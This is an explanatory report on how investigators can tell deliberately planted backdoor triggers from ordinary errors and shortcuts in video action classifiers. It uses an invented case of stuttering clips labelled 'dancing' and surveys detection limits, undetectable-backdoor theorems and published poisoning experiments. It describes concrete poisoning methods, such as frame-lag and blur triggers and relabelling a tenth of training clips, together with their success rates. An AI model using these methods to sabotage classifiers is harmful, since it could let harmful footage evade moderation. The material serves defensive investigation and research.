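# Telling planted triggers from ordinary errors in video classifiers

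## Video classifiers, planted triggers and ordinary errors

A video classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a clip and returns one label from a fixed list. Most research on these models concerns human actions. Kinetics-400, a standard benchmark, has about 240,000 training videos in 400 action classes, and Something-Something v2 covers 174 basic actions with everyday objects. Some of the models' mistakes form error clusters, in which clips that share a feature, such as stutter, blur, a logo or a background, all receive the same wrong label. The shared feature is a candidate cue, meaning that its role in the errors and its origin are not yet known.

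A cluster of errors may come from sabotage or from honest training data with a gap or a bias in it. A saboteur with access to the training data can teach a model to give a chosen label, the target class, whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a US intelligence research programme on sabotaged models. It acknowledges that when a network keeps misclassifying one category of input, it can be hard to tell a trojan (the report's word for a planted trigger response) from bad training. The programme built 19,264 models, about half of them sabotaged, and false positives remained a major problem throughout.

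### From clip to label

A video usually has more frames than a network can process at once, so the first step discards most of them. Uniform sampling cuts the video into equal segments and takes one frame from each. Dense sampling takes a continuous run of frames from one part of the video. Chen, Panda and colleagues (2020) found in *Deep Analysis of CNN-based Spatio-temporal Representations for Action Recognition* that uniform sampling was more accurate when the model gets a single clip, since a dense clip covers only part of the video. Developers of densely sampled models compensate by testing several clips per video and combining the predictions.

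SlowFast, an influential design from Facebook's AI laboratory, shows the whole procedure. In *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018) take ten clips spaced evenly along the video. They scale each clip so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cut three square crops that together cover the picture. The network scores each of the 30 resulting views for every class, and the class with the highest average score becomes the label. Within a clip of 64 frames, the network's Slow pathway processes every sixteenth frame and its Fast pathway every second frame. During training, each step instead uses one randomly chosen clip and one random crop.

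Testing with many views is still common. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses three crops with eight clips on Kinetics-400 and two clips on Something-Something v2, and *OmniStream* (2026) uses the same settings. But *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) uses one clip and one crop.

Networks also differ in how they handle time. A per-frame (2D) network applies an image model to each sampled frame and then merges the results. *Temporal Segment Networks* (2016) describes the simplest version, which evenly averages the predictions for a few short snippets. If each snippet is a single frame, the order of the frames has no effect on the label. A space-time (3D) network has filters that span several frames, so it can respond to change from one frame to the next. Many newer models fall in between. Some 2D networks pass information between neighbouring frames, and video transformers weigh frames against one another. Knowing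 the design can help an investigator narrow down the cause of errors. A network that only averages single-frame predictions can barely detect stutter, so if its errors are concentrated in stuttering clips, the more likely cause is something visible in the individual frames, such as compression damage.

Sampling and cropping can also hide a cue. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Look, Listen, and Attack* that a trigger in one frame may not be sampled and a trigger in a corner may be cropped out. Under the SlowFast settings, the ten clips from a ten-second video at 30 frames a second overlap, and a single altered frame near the middle falls inside two or three of them. The Slow pathway will usually skip that frame, and the Fast pathway will process it about half the time. Even if it flipped every view of three clips, 21 of the 30 views would be unaffected and the average would probably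 still favour the right class. A logo in the far left of a widescreen picture appears in only one of the three crops, or 10 of the 30 views, and a test that uses just the central crop misses it. Sparser sampling makes a brief cue even easier to miss. In *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026), which concerns question answering about videos, sampling one frame every ten seconds rarely caught a brief anomaly.

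Blur covers the whole picture and usually the whole clip, so it survives most of this. Stutter is less certain to survive. A two-frame freeze hardly changes the input to a pathway that takes every sixteenth frame, but a pathway that takes every second frame may get the same picture twice. An error cluster can therefore appear or vanish when someone changes the test settings, so an investigator who wants to reproduce one needs the original settings.

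### The stuttering-clip case

In this invented example, a video-sharing service runs an action classifier with 50 classes and sends every clip the model labels "fighting" to a human reviewer. A moderator notices that when a clip freezes for a few frames and then jumps ahead, the model tends to label it "dancing" whatever it shows, even a fight. The service bought its training clips, already labelled, from a contractor.

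This behavior could have arisen in several ways. An employee of the contractor may have added stutter to some clips of fights and labelled them "dancing" so that violent footage could later slip past review. The contractor may instead have collected its dance clips from live streams that often buffered, which would have made stutter a good predictor of dancing. Or the training set may have held hardly any stuttering clips, and repeated frames may happen to produce internal signals similar to those produced by dancing.

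Stutter is a realistic cue because it has been documented both as an ordinary fault and as a planted trigger. In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers on 90 everyday disturbances, one of which froze random frames to imitate buffering. *Lost in Transmission* (2022) reports that accuracy falls as a network connection loses more data packets. Hammoud and colleagues used a lag of two or three frames as a planted trigger because a human inspector would take it for a glitch.

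### Four things that behave alike

A backdoor is planted when someone deliberately trains a model to respond to a trigger. This is usually done by poisoning, which means deliberately altering training examples or their labels. In the frame-lag experiment, Hammoud and colleagues added the lag to 10% of the training clips, relabeled those clips as the target class and trained the model as normal. The model then assigned lagging test clips to that class more than 97% of the time. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters clips but leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

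A natural vulnerability is a trigger-like response that arose from training that nobody tampered with. For still images, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives an example from a normally trained VGG16 network, where a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels acts like a planted one and is a fifth of the size of the planted patch beside it. The paper's term is "natural backdoor". Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent to manipulate the model, which a weakness alone does not show.

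A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without defining the class. For example, Reese and colleagues note that image models may learn to associate cows with grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the resulting decision rule, which does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions. Video classifiers have many opportunities to learn such rules because many action labels can be guessed from a single frame, which is why *V-JEPA 2* classes Kinetics-400 as a test of appearance. A shortcut can cause a natural vulnerability. If the dance clips came from buffering live streams, stutter is the shortcut, and the model's tendency to label stuttering fights "dancing" is the vulnerability.

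A universal adversarial perturbation is one computed change that fools a finished model on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined it for images as a single vector *v*, small enough to be nearly invisible, for which

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where k(x) is the label the model gives image x, and 1 − δ is the share of images the attacker wants to fool. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current *v* fails to change an image's label, it adds the smallest further change that does, then shrinks the total back to the permitted size. For six image networks the result changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images that had played no part in the computation. On video, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) describes a separate flicker computed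 for each of 100 Kinetics classes, which made the model misclassify on average 90.2% of the videos in the class.

A universal adversarial perturbation can closely resemble a backdoor, even though it requires no tampering with the training data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most fooled images were assigned to a few "dominant labels", although their algorithm did not target a particular label. An observer would see one fixed pattern sending many inputs to one class.

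The boundary between natural vulnerabilities and universal perturbations is partly a matter of convention, because researchers look for both by optimisation. In *Securing Code Understanding*, a study of models that process program code, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by the training data. A natural trigger is a feature that occurs in that data and that the model has come to rely on, while a universal perturbation need not correspond to anything meaningful. By that standard, the stuttering clips are unlikely to be universal perturbations, because stutter occurs in ordinary uploads and a computed pattern would not unless someone added it. The remaining explanations are a planted backdoor and a natural vulnerability, which may or may not come from a shortcut.

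### Cause, training and intent

"Is this model backdoored?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether the cue causes the errors at all. Perhaps most stuttering uploads come from phones in dark nightclubs, and the darkness rather than the stutter produces the label "dancing". The investigator can settle this by adding stutter to smooth clips, replacing stuttering clips with smooth recordings of the same scene, and checking whether the label changes with the stutter. These experiments don't require knowing how the model was made.

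Another question is whether the model learned its response from unusual training examples. Investigators can check how many stuttering clips the training set contains and how they are labeled, then retrain the model without them. If the response disappears, those clips were probably its source. Investigators can also compare the model with reference models, which are similar models trained on data believed to be clean. If those models share the response, unusual examples aren't needed to explain it.

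A batch of stuttering clips labelled "dancing" might be an attack or a careless import from a live-stream archive. In either case, the training algorithm treats the stutter as a feature that predicts the label. To judge whether someone intended this, investigators need to know who supplied the clips, whether anyone edited them after collection, and whether the labels contradict what the clips plainly show. An identical freeze at the same point in every clip would also be more suspicious than the irregular stops of real buffering.

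The three questions can have different answers. If the cause was a careless import, the answer is yes to the first two but no to the third. An attacker can also leave the training data alone and change a finished model's weights directly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks of this kind, which may leave no clear trace in the data. A clean training set is therefore evidence against poisoning, but it doesn't rule out sabotage.

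### What an investigator may have

How far anyone gets with these questions depends on access.

| Available material | What it allows | Question it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | Submitting altered clips and recording the labels | Does the cue cause the errors? |
| Model weights | Examining internal activations; trigger reconstruction, a search by optimisation for a small input change that sends many inputs to one class | How does the response compare with those of reference models? |
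| Clean test clips | Measuring normal accuracy; adding the cue to clips known to be sound | Does the cue cause the errors? |
| Training set | Counting clips with the cue under each label; retraining without them | Did unusual examples teach the response? |
| Records of where the data came from | Tracing suspect clips to a supplier, a date and an editing history | Did someone intend it? |

A company can have some of these without the others. It may hold its training set but have lost all record of where the data came from, or it may have bought a finished model and received only the weights. Reese and colleagues designed their programme for the second situation, because organisations that take models from vendors or public repositories often can see little or none of the training data. In the stuttering-clip case, the service has everything except the records, which the contractor keeps.

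The test clips may also be unreliable. If the service set aside part of the contractor's delivery for testing, any link between stutter and dancing in the training clips will also appear in the test clips, and a model that relies on that link will score well on them.

### Measuring the response and weighing the evidence

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test clips that the model classifies correctly. If the service tests 1,000 smooth clips, 20 from each of its 50 classes, and the model gets 900 right, its clean accuracy is 90%. This figure is little help in telling whether an error was planted, because an attacker aims to leave clean accuracy unchanged and a shortcut can even raise it.

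The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of clips from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the cue is present. The service takes the 980 clips that do not show dancing and adds stutter to each. If the model labels 784 of them "dancing", the ASR is 784/980, or 80%. The same clips without stutter provide the baseline. If the model already called 10 of them "dancing", about 1%, then stutter accounts for nearly all of the effect. Despite its name, the measure also applies to clean models. Hammoud and colleagues exclude clips that belong to the target class, whereas Abbasi and colleagues' formula averages over all test clips. The difference is small with 50 classes, but with two equally common classes, a perfect classifier that ignored the cue would score zero on the first definition and 50% on the second.

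A test for poisoned models has its own error rates. Its false alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags, or the share of clean clips if it inspects single clips. Suppose the service runs a test that flags 10 of 200 clean reference models, a false alarm rate of 5%, and 60 of 100 models that the service deliberately poisoned with stutter. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if a trigger was planted than if it was not. For a flag, the ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12. For no flag, it is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, which is weak evidence that no trigger was planted.

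A ratio of 12 multiplies the prior odds of sabotage by 12. It does not mean that sabotage is twelve times more likely than an honest cause. If one such model in 100 is sabotaged, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 12:99, a probability of about 11%. If other evidence had already raised the probability to one in five, the same flag raises it to 75%. The ratio is also uncertain. With 10 flags among 200 models, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%, which puts the ratio between roughly 7 and 25. Ratios from separate tests can be multiplied together only if the tests do not tend to be wrong about the same models.

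The choice of reference models can matter more than any of this. The service began its inquiry because its classifier mislabels stuttering clips, so the fair comparison is with clean models that also mislabel them. Suppose 20 of the 200 reference models have that weakness, and they account for 8 of the 10 false alarms. The false alarm rate among these models is then 40%, the likelihood ratio drops from 12 to 1.5, and a prior chance of one in five rises only to about 27%. A similar problem arose in the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, where the teams building detectors had to add filters against false positives that were often just ordinary misclassification.

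## Why no test can separate the two explanations without assumptions

The service needs to know how often unpoisoned data would produce the same response before it can weigh the evidence about the stuttering clips, and the clips alone don't show this. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without some knowledge of what natural data look like, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data. Their experiments use still images, but the reasoning applies equally to video.

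### The argument and its examples

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. The idea comes from robust statistics, where most of the data follow a distribution of a known type and an adversary supplies the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that it carries over to pictures. Their argument has four premises:

1. To find outliers, an investigator needs a description of normal data, for example that the measurements roughly follow a bell curve.
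2. Almost no such description exists for natural images.
3. A trigger is one more feature. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, so "contains the trigger" qualifies just as "contains cat ears" does.
4. Attackers can use triggers that look natural, and honest data contain features that work as triggers.

If all four hold, nothing in the data set itself marks a feature as planted.

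The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which three examples support. In one experiment, the researchers generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto cat images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the "cat" labels because they were still correct. Models trained on these images were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

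The other two examples involve no tampering. "Tennis ball" is an ImageNet class, and adding a tennis ball to another picture can make a normally trained model give it that label. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where adding deer antlers to other images made models more likely to label them "deer".

The hat example shows how a detector can miss an attack because a poisoned data set looks like an unpoisoned one. Unpoisoned data can also produce a trigger-like response and cause a false alarm, as the tennis ball and antler examples show. Those two examples are weaker evidence, because a picture with a tennis ball in it does contain a tennis ball, and antlers help make a deer recognisable. Stutter isn't part of dancing, so a response to it looks more suspicious than a response to antlers, but only because people know something about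 dancing that isn't in the files.

If a saboteur and an honest live-stream archive would have produced exactly the same training set, no test that uses only that set, or a model trained on it, can tell them apart. The test is equally likely to raise a flag in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. In practice, the training sets may differ because an attacker's edits can leave marks. Khaddaj and colleagues call their hat images only "somewhat" realistic, and suggest that more careful editing or an image generator could make them pass as unmodified. Some attackers will leave editing marks and others won't, so a test can catch particular attacks but isn't guaranteed to catch them all.

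### What the limit rules out

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a limit of this kind in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They measure a detector's error as the average of its false alarm rate and the rate at which it misses poisoned models, so a coin toss scores 1/2. A detector with that score flags clean and poisoned models equally often, which gives its flags a likelihood ratio of 1.

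Their theorem covers detectors that have the trained model, the whole training set, or even the training set together with the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible examples is infinite, each of these detectors does no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. Catching every attack therefore requires some information about what the attacker does, even when the distribution of clean data is known exactly.

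The finite number of possible digital images hardly helps, because guaranteeing an error of at most 10% on pictures of ImageNet's size would require at least 10 to the power of 181,252 training images, even if clean and poisoned images overlapped by no more than 0.1%. For a clip of 64 such frames, the same formula gives an exponent of about 11.6 million. These figures are for a guarantee against every conceivable kind of data and attack, including many that no camera or attacker would produce. Pichler and colleagues rule out a universal detector but accept that detection can work in specific scenarios.

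An investigator who has a candidate cue faces a much easier problem. The service can reduce each training clip to two facts, whether it stutters and whether its label is "dancing", which gives four kinds of clip. Pichler and colleagues prove that detection is possible when there are few kinds and the investigator knows how common each is in honest data. Suppose that stuttering clips labelled "dancing" make up 1% of honest data, and that a saboteur replaced 10% of the training set with such clips. By their formula, 3,600 training clips are enough to keep the error below 10%. In practice a few hundred would be enough, because the share of such clips would rise from 1% to about 11%.

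The conclusion then depends on the 1% figure. If the contractor took its dance clips from a live-stream archive, an honest share of 11% may be just as plausible, and the count no longer separates the two explanations. But the service now has a question about one archive, which someone can inspect, instead of a question about all natural video, which no one can answer.

This limit also does not apply to experiments on whether stutter causes the errors, or to evidence from outside the data set. The editing history or the contractor's messages may differ between sabotage and accident even when the finished clips do not.

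### Four assumptions and where they fail

Since a detector without assumptions is impossible, Khaddaj and colleagues examined the assumptions behind existing defences and found four kinds.

**Separability in the model's internal representation.** Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal activations. An attacker can design poisoned examples that blend in, but even attacks not designed this way can evade these defences. In one image test by Khaddaj and colleagues, with 1.5% of the training set poisoned, the model classified only 20% of triggered images correctly. Two defences of this type left that accuracy at 20%, and a third raised it to 31%. Against one clean-label attack, the third defence raised accuracy on triggered images from 42% to 86%.

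For video, the assumption is that fights with added stutter lie apart from real dance clips, which may well be true because fights and dances look different. But an untampered batch from a single streaming platform could also lie apart, because its clips share a resolution, camera position or compression setting.

Other defences assume that the trigger is small or changes the pixels only slightly. The hat breaks this assumption, since it can be large and in plain view without looking out of place. In video, a corner logo fits the assumption, but stutter and blur can alter every pixel in a frame, and viewers still take them for a technical fault.

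*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) states a related requirement. In much of that work, the defender must know that the attacker adds a pattern to the image, although the paper also describes a detector for other kinds of change. A freeze does not add a fixed pattern to the pixels, because the repeated frame is different in every clip.

**The effect on clean accuracy.** A third group of defences assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. This is reasonable when the poisoned examples have wrong labels, but it can fail in clean-label attacks, where correctly labelled examples may still teach the model something useful. Khaddaj and colleagues tested one such defence on eight image attacks. It restored accuracy on triggered images to at least 85% in all four attacks with wrong labels and in two of the four clean-label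 attacks. In the other two, it reached 82% and 71%, compared with about 86% on clean images.

If the saboteur relabelled stuttering fights as "dancing", removing those clips should leave accuracy on smooth clips unchanged or improve it. But removing real dance clips to which the saboteur added stutter may reduce accuracy somewhat, just as removing untampered ones would. The assumption can also make ordinary errors look planted, because carelessly mislabelled clips do not help accuracy either.

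**The structure of clean data.** The last group of methods assumes that the features a model needs appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. One method splits the training set into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a few poisoned examples can influence only a few of the models. This can guarantee that no attack below a certain size will succeed. But many features that matter for accuracy are rare in real data, so the guarantee covers only small attacks unless the user accepts a less accurate classifier. For example, a video service might have only a few clips of a regional dance, and a method that ignores such rare features would ignore the dance too. The attacker may also alter more examples than the guarantee covers. In the frame-lag experiment by Hammoud and colleagues, 10% of the training clips carried the trigger.

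Many detectors also assume that the investigator has some data known to be clean. The 2019 detector needs an independent labelled set with images from every class. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that clean data can be very hard to obtain for crowdsourced video, because someone would have to monitor how contributors record and upload it.

Some tests make an assumption about natural vulnerabilities instead. *EX-RAY* (2021) treats a trigger as natural if it consists of features that distinguish the target class from the class under attack. Researchers can check this assumption on models they know to be clean, but too few do. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defence papers evaluate only backdoored models and report no false positive rate for clean ones. Researchers need that rate to calculate a likelihood ratio.

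### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A separate line of research uses cryptography to show that some backdoors are undetectable. It began with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which considers a saboteur who trains the model and keeps a secret key for producing triggered inputs. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the sabotaged model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

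The result depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box tester also has the weights and, in the 2022 paper, the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a white-box tester can also run every black-box check.

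Three papers from 2026 extend the white-box result: *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues; *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* by Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues; and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa. The last also discusses a 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues.

| Result | Tester's access | Models covered | Status |
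|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Black-box | Any classifier | Proved, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | White-box | Two types of network with one hidden layer of random features | Proved, if certain lattice problems (for one type) or planted-clique problems (for the other) are hard |
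| Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024 | White-box | A class of neural networks and language models | Proved under strong cryptographic assumptions, but far from practical |
| Choudhary and colleagues, 2026 | White-box | Pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers | Proved, if sparse PCA is hard (detecting a faint pattern along a hidden direction in random noise) |
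| Eggen and colleagues, 2026 | White-box | Image classifiers of two common designs | Conjectured |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | White-box, with unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Undetectability proved outright; the saboteur's advantage over outsiders rests on cryptographic assumptions |

The theorem of Choudhary and colleagues comes closest to covering the models that people use, but it makes an unusual comparison between the sabotaged model and a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that honest training would not naturally produce such noisy weights.

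Choudhary and colleagues also tested three existing detectors on nine combinations of network and image data set. The detectors' average advantage over guessing was 0.12. If this is the share of sabotaged models flagged minus the share of clean models flagged, a detector that flags 5% of clean models would flag 17% of sabotaged ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.4. The attack also lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses.

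Bogdanov and colleagues give the strongest guarantee, but for a narrower class of models. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Their backdoor lets the saboteur find two very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output, whereas the triggers in this report send many inputs to one class. Such pairs also exist in models of this type without a backdoor, but nobody can feasibly find them.

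The same paper raises a problem with the 2022 work, which did not examine whether an outsider without the key could fool the model just as well. For the construction based on lattice problems, Bogdanov and colleagues report that an outsider can fool the model better than the saboteur can. This backdoor is undetectable, but it adds little to the model's existing weaknesses.

### How the two limits differ

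The indistinguishability argument depends on missing knowledge, so more computing power would not help an investigator who does not know how often honest dance clips stutter. In most of the undetectability theorems, the tester knows exactly what honest training would produce, but the comparison would take too long to compute. The exception is the theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues, in which the two kinds of model are almost identical statistically.

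Khaddaj and colleagues also consider a different saboteur, someone who alters training examples, as the contractor's employee might have done, whereas the cryptographic results concern someone who trains the model or edits its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because known statistical methods can find its traces.

The theorems have little bearing on an error cluster that someone has already found. Under the 2022 definition, triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, or a tester would come across them. Stutter is common in everyday uploads, and a moderator noticed the errors without any key, so even if someone planted that response, it is not an undetectable backdoor. The theorems matter more when a service buys a finished model and finds nothing in testing, because the trainer could still have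 planted a backdoor.

### Narrower positive results

Some models can't learn a backdoor. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that a poisoning attack of the kind it defines requires spare memorisation capacity, meaning room to learn irrelevant rules on top of the correct one. This offers little reassurance about video classifiers, since the networks in the frame-lag experiment had enough capacity to learn the trigger.

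In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can recognise a triggered input when it arrives. The attacker starts with an honest function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and changes the function's answer on that trigger and on at most a small share ε of all inputs. With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. The defender uses random samples to predict what the answer should be and compares the prediction with the altered function's output.

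This result requires the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose it, the honest and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which came first, much as with the hats. The guarantee therefore does not apply to a saboteur who picks stutter because it looks like an ordinary glitch.

Another response is to remove backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The user repeats this many times with different values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right even if the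 program gives a wrong answer when asked for x + y directly.

For machine-learning models, the method requires assumptions about the true labels, for example that they nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. Nobody has such a formula for telling fights from dances. The paper also proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because for data in general, cleaning a suspect model through queries takes at least as much work as training a new one.

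## Experiments that plant triggers in video classifiers

No test can catch every planted trigger, but an investigator can compare a suspect model with models that researchers poisoned on purpose. These models show how strong a planted trigger's effect can be, how much it lowers accuracy on clean clips, and how many poisoned training clips are needed to plant it. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the investigator also needs figures from unpoisoned models, but the published results of the main experiments on video classifiers do not include them.

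All of these experiments use the same two small benchmarks. UCF-101 has 13,320 clips in 101 action classes, and HMDB-51 has about 7,000 clips in 51 classes.

### Poisoning with correct labels

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, the first study of the subject, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) found that an attack designed for images barely worked on video. The attack adds a fixed patch and faint noise to examples of the target class and leaves their labels correct. With 30% of the target class altered, the attack success rate was 78.2% on the CIFAR-10 image dataset but only 1.1% on the UCF-101 video dataset, about the same as guessing at random among its 101 classes.

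Zhao and colleagues attributed low attack success rates (ASR) to four conditions: the extra dimension of video, high resolution, many classes with few examples each, and correct labels. All their tests used correct labels. Adding one of the other conditions at a time lowered the ASR to 47.2% for video, 25.2% for high resolution and 43.7% for many classes with few examples each. The comparison is rough because each condition was tested on a different data set.

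Their own trigger worked much better. It was a small patch of noise that differed in each frame. They computed it on a clean-trained model so that it already pushed clips toward the target class. They tested it on I3D, a 3D network made by extending an image network's filters over time. With 0.3% of the UCF-101 training data altered, the ASR was 82.2%, and it ranged from 70.2% to 91.3% across ten different target classes. Clean accuracy did not obviously decline. An investigator inspecting such a training set would find correctly labelled clips with a small patch of flickering noise in one corner.

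This trigger is partly a universal adversarial perturbation, because it was designed to fool an unpoisoned model. Some of the 82.2% may therefore come from the perturbation alone, not from the poisoned clips, and the published rates do not separate the two effects.

### Poisoning with changed labels

Hammoud and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about image-style triggers. They altered 10% of the training clips and relabelled them as the first class in the data set. They trained I3D on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, a part of Kinetics-400 in which sound helps identify the action. They also used UCF-101 to train SlowFast and TSM, a 2D network that passes information between neighbouring frames.

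Five of their triggers came from image research: a patch, a faint overlaid picture, faint stripes, a slight warping and a faint frequency pattern. Each had a fixed version and a version that changed from frame to frame. Together with three glitch triggers, this gave 51 combinations of trigger, data set and network. The ASR was above 95% in all but one, the fixed overlaid picture on HMDB-51, where it was 86.7%. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 2.6 percentage points and sometimes rose.

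The two studies differ in how they label poisoned clips and how many they poison, so their results conflict less than they seem to. When clips of other actions, such as cycling, are labelled "applying eye make-up", the action does not predict the label, and the trigger is the one feature that all those clips share. When the label is correct, the classifier can already predict it from the action, so learning the trigger as well hardly reduces the training error. A clean-label attacker can alter only clips of the target class, which make up about 1% of UCF-101, and so cannot poison 10% of the dataset as Hammoud and colleagues did.

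For the video service, this means a saboteur would find it easier to relabel stuttering fight clips than to add stutter to real dance clips. The relabelled clips are also easier to detect, because anyone who watches them can see that the label is wrong.

### Triggers made of ordinary glitches

Hammoud and colleagues used three glitch triggers: frame lag, compression damage and motion blur. These are the closest to the stuttering-clip case, and each affected only a few of the 32 frames the network received. The table shows the results for I3D as percentages.

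| Training data | ASR: UCF-101 | ASR: HMDB-51 | ASR: Kinetics-Sounds | Clean accuracy: UCF-101 | Clean accuracy: HMDB-51 | Clean accuracy: Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | not reported | not reported | not reported | 93.95 | 69.59 | 81.41 |
| Frame lag | 97.20 | 98.76 | 98.19 | 92.94 | 68.04 | 82.51 |
| Compression damage | 99.87 | 99.22 | 98.51 | 94.26 | 69.22 | 81.74 |
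| Motion blur | 99.92 | 97.52 | 99.22 | 93.97 | 68.17 | 82.19 |

The other two networks learned the same glitches equally well. On UCF-101 the ASR was at least 99.5% for SlowFast and 97.9% for TSM, and clean accuracy changed by at most about 0.3 points. So a cue that looks like an everyday fault is no evidence against sabotage. In I3D, frame lag lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 and 1.6 points on two data sets and raised it by 1.1 on the third, changes that an investigator would hardly notice.

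The first row of the table doesn't show how often an unpoisoned I3D assigns the same lagging clips to the target class, and these missing figures are the most important ones for telling sabotage from accident. If the rate were 2%, poisoning would account for nearly all of the 97.2%. If it were 40%, a cluster of lagging clips with the same wrong label would not be unusual in a clean model. The rate could be measured without new training by running the lagging test clips through the baseline model.

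The true figure is probably low, because the target class was an arbitrary choice. In UCF-101 the first class is "applying eye make-up", and there is no obvious reason why lag would push clips toward it rather than any of the other 100 classes. But nobody at the service picked "dancing" in advance, so the relevant rate is how often clean models send stuttering clips to whichever wrong class receives the most of them. That rate is at least as high as the rate for a class picked in advance, and could be much higher.

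In the supplement by Hammoud and colleagues, some of the fainter image-style triggers failed to take hold when they covered few frames, and the ASR stayed between 3.5% and 6.4%. That range gives a hint of the background rate, but none of the failed triggers was a glitch, and the models were not clean. They had trained on data in which about a tenth of the clips carried the target label for no visible reason, which may have made them favour that label in general.

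### A faint trigger spread over time

All these triggers sit in single frames or short runs of frames. In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) spread the trigger over the whole clip. They treated the clip as a sum of patterns that vary at different rates across the picture and over time, strengthened some of them slightly, and turned the result back into video. Every pixel changes a little, and no single frame holds the whole trigger.

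A viewer would probably see nothing wrong, although Li and colleagues relied on two standard measures of picture similarity and did not test this with people. A poisoned training set would therefore seem to contain ordinary clips with wrong labels, which someone checking by eye might blame on careless labelling.

They relabelled 20% of the training clips, drawn from every class, and tested four 3D networks: SlowFast, I3D, S3D and Res(2+1)D. The last two use separate filters for space and time. The third data set contains signs from Greek Sign Language. All figures in the table are percentages. The first accuracy figure is for a model trained on clean data, and the second is for the poisoned model.

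| Network | UCF-101: accuracy | UCF-101: ASR | HMDB-51: accuracy | HMDB-51: ASR | Sign language: accuracy | Sign language: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 84.5 → 81.0 | 97.9 | 60.6 → 59.8 | 97.6 | 95.3 → 89.6 | 99.9 |
| Res(2+1)D | 77.4 → 69.9 | 99.4 | 53.6 → 53.0 | 99.6 | 95.6 → 91.1 | 100.0 |
| S3D | 90.6 → 90.3 | 96.9 | 69.3 → 67.5 | 90.4 | 95.4 → 93.8 | 100.0 |
| I3D | 89.0 → 87.5 | 97.3 | 66.6 → 59.0 | 85.0 | 94.2 → 92.2 | 99.5 |

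A video transformer, TimeSformer, was just as vulnerable, with an ASR of 97.8% on UCF-101.

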